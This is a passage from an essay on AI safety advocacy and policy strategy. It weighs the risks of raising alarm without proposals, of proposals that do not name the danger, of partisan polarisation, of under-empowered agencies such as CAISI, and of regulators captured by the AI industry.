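A campaign can alarm people without telling them what to do. Segerie accepts the researcher Richard Ngo's criticism that raising awareness without a concrete proposal can make things worse, because some people who learn how powerful AI may become will race to build it. He adds that OpenAI's founders started it partly out of such concern.

The opposite mistake is to make a proposal without naming the danger. About ten organisations, most of which had signed a call for international limits on AI, once sent a joint submission to an international consultation. The submission mentioned no specific risk, because they hoped officials would then keep reading. Segerie's think tank refused to sign it. He argues that officials who never learn the reason for a recommendation can't defend it once it becomes inconvenient.

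Coalitions and public movements can turn AI safety into a partisan cause. Leicht wrote that Republicans associated AI safety with the Biden administration, while Democrats did not care enough to fight for it. The midterm results may have strengthened that association, since hostility to data centres helped Democrats. Seeking sponsors from both parties before endorsing a bill offers some protection, though it will slow many bills and weaken some. A movement also can't control everyone who acts in its name. According to Transformer, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after an activist allegedly made a threat, and two protest groups had to issue statements condemning violence.

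Capacity-building can produce a competent agency that nobody has to listen to, and CAISI came close to that in 2026. More money would not have made the White House listen to its findings. Advocates who win a larger budget for such an agency should also ask for the agency to have a legal right to publish its findings, and for a requirement that companies fix serious faults or explain publicly why they have not.

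An agency can also come to see the world as the industry does. Governments hire from AI companies because most of the experts work there, and many officials later go back. Agencies also come to depend on the industry without anyone changing jobs. Pahlka found that when government officials have to say what they might use AI for, most ask the companies that sell it to them. Industry experts can be a good influence, depending on which companies they come from. Many of those on the ozone treaty's technical panels worked for firms that used ozone-depleting chemicals. An AI regulator could look for similar people at banks, hospitals and security firms, which have to deal with the models' faults.
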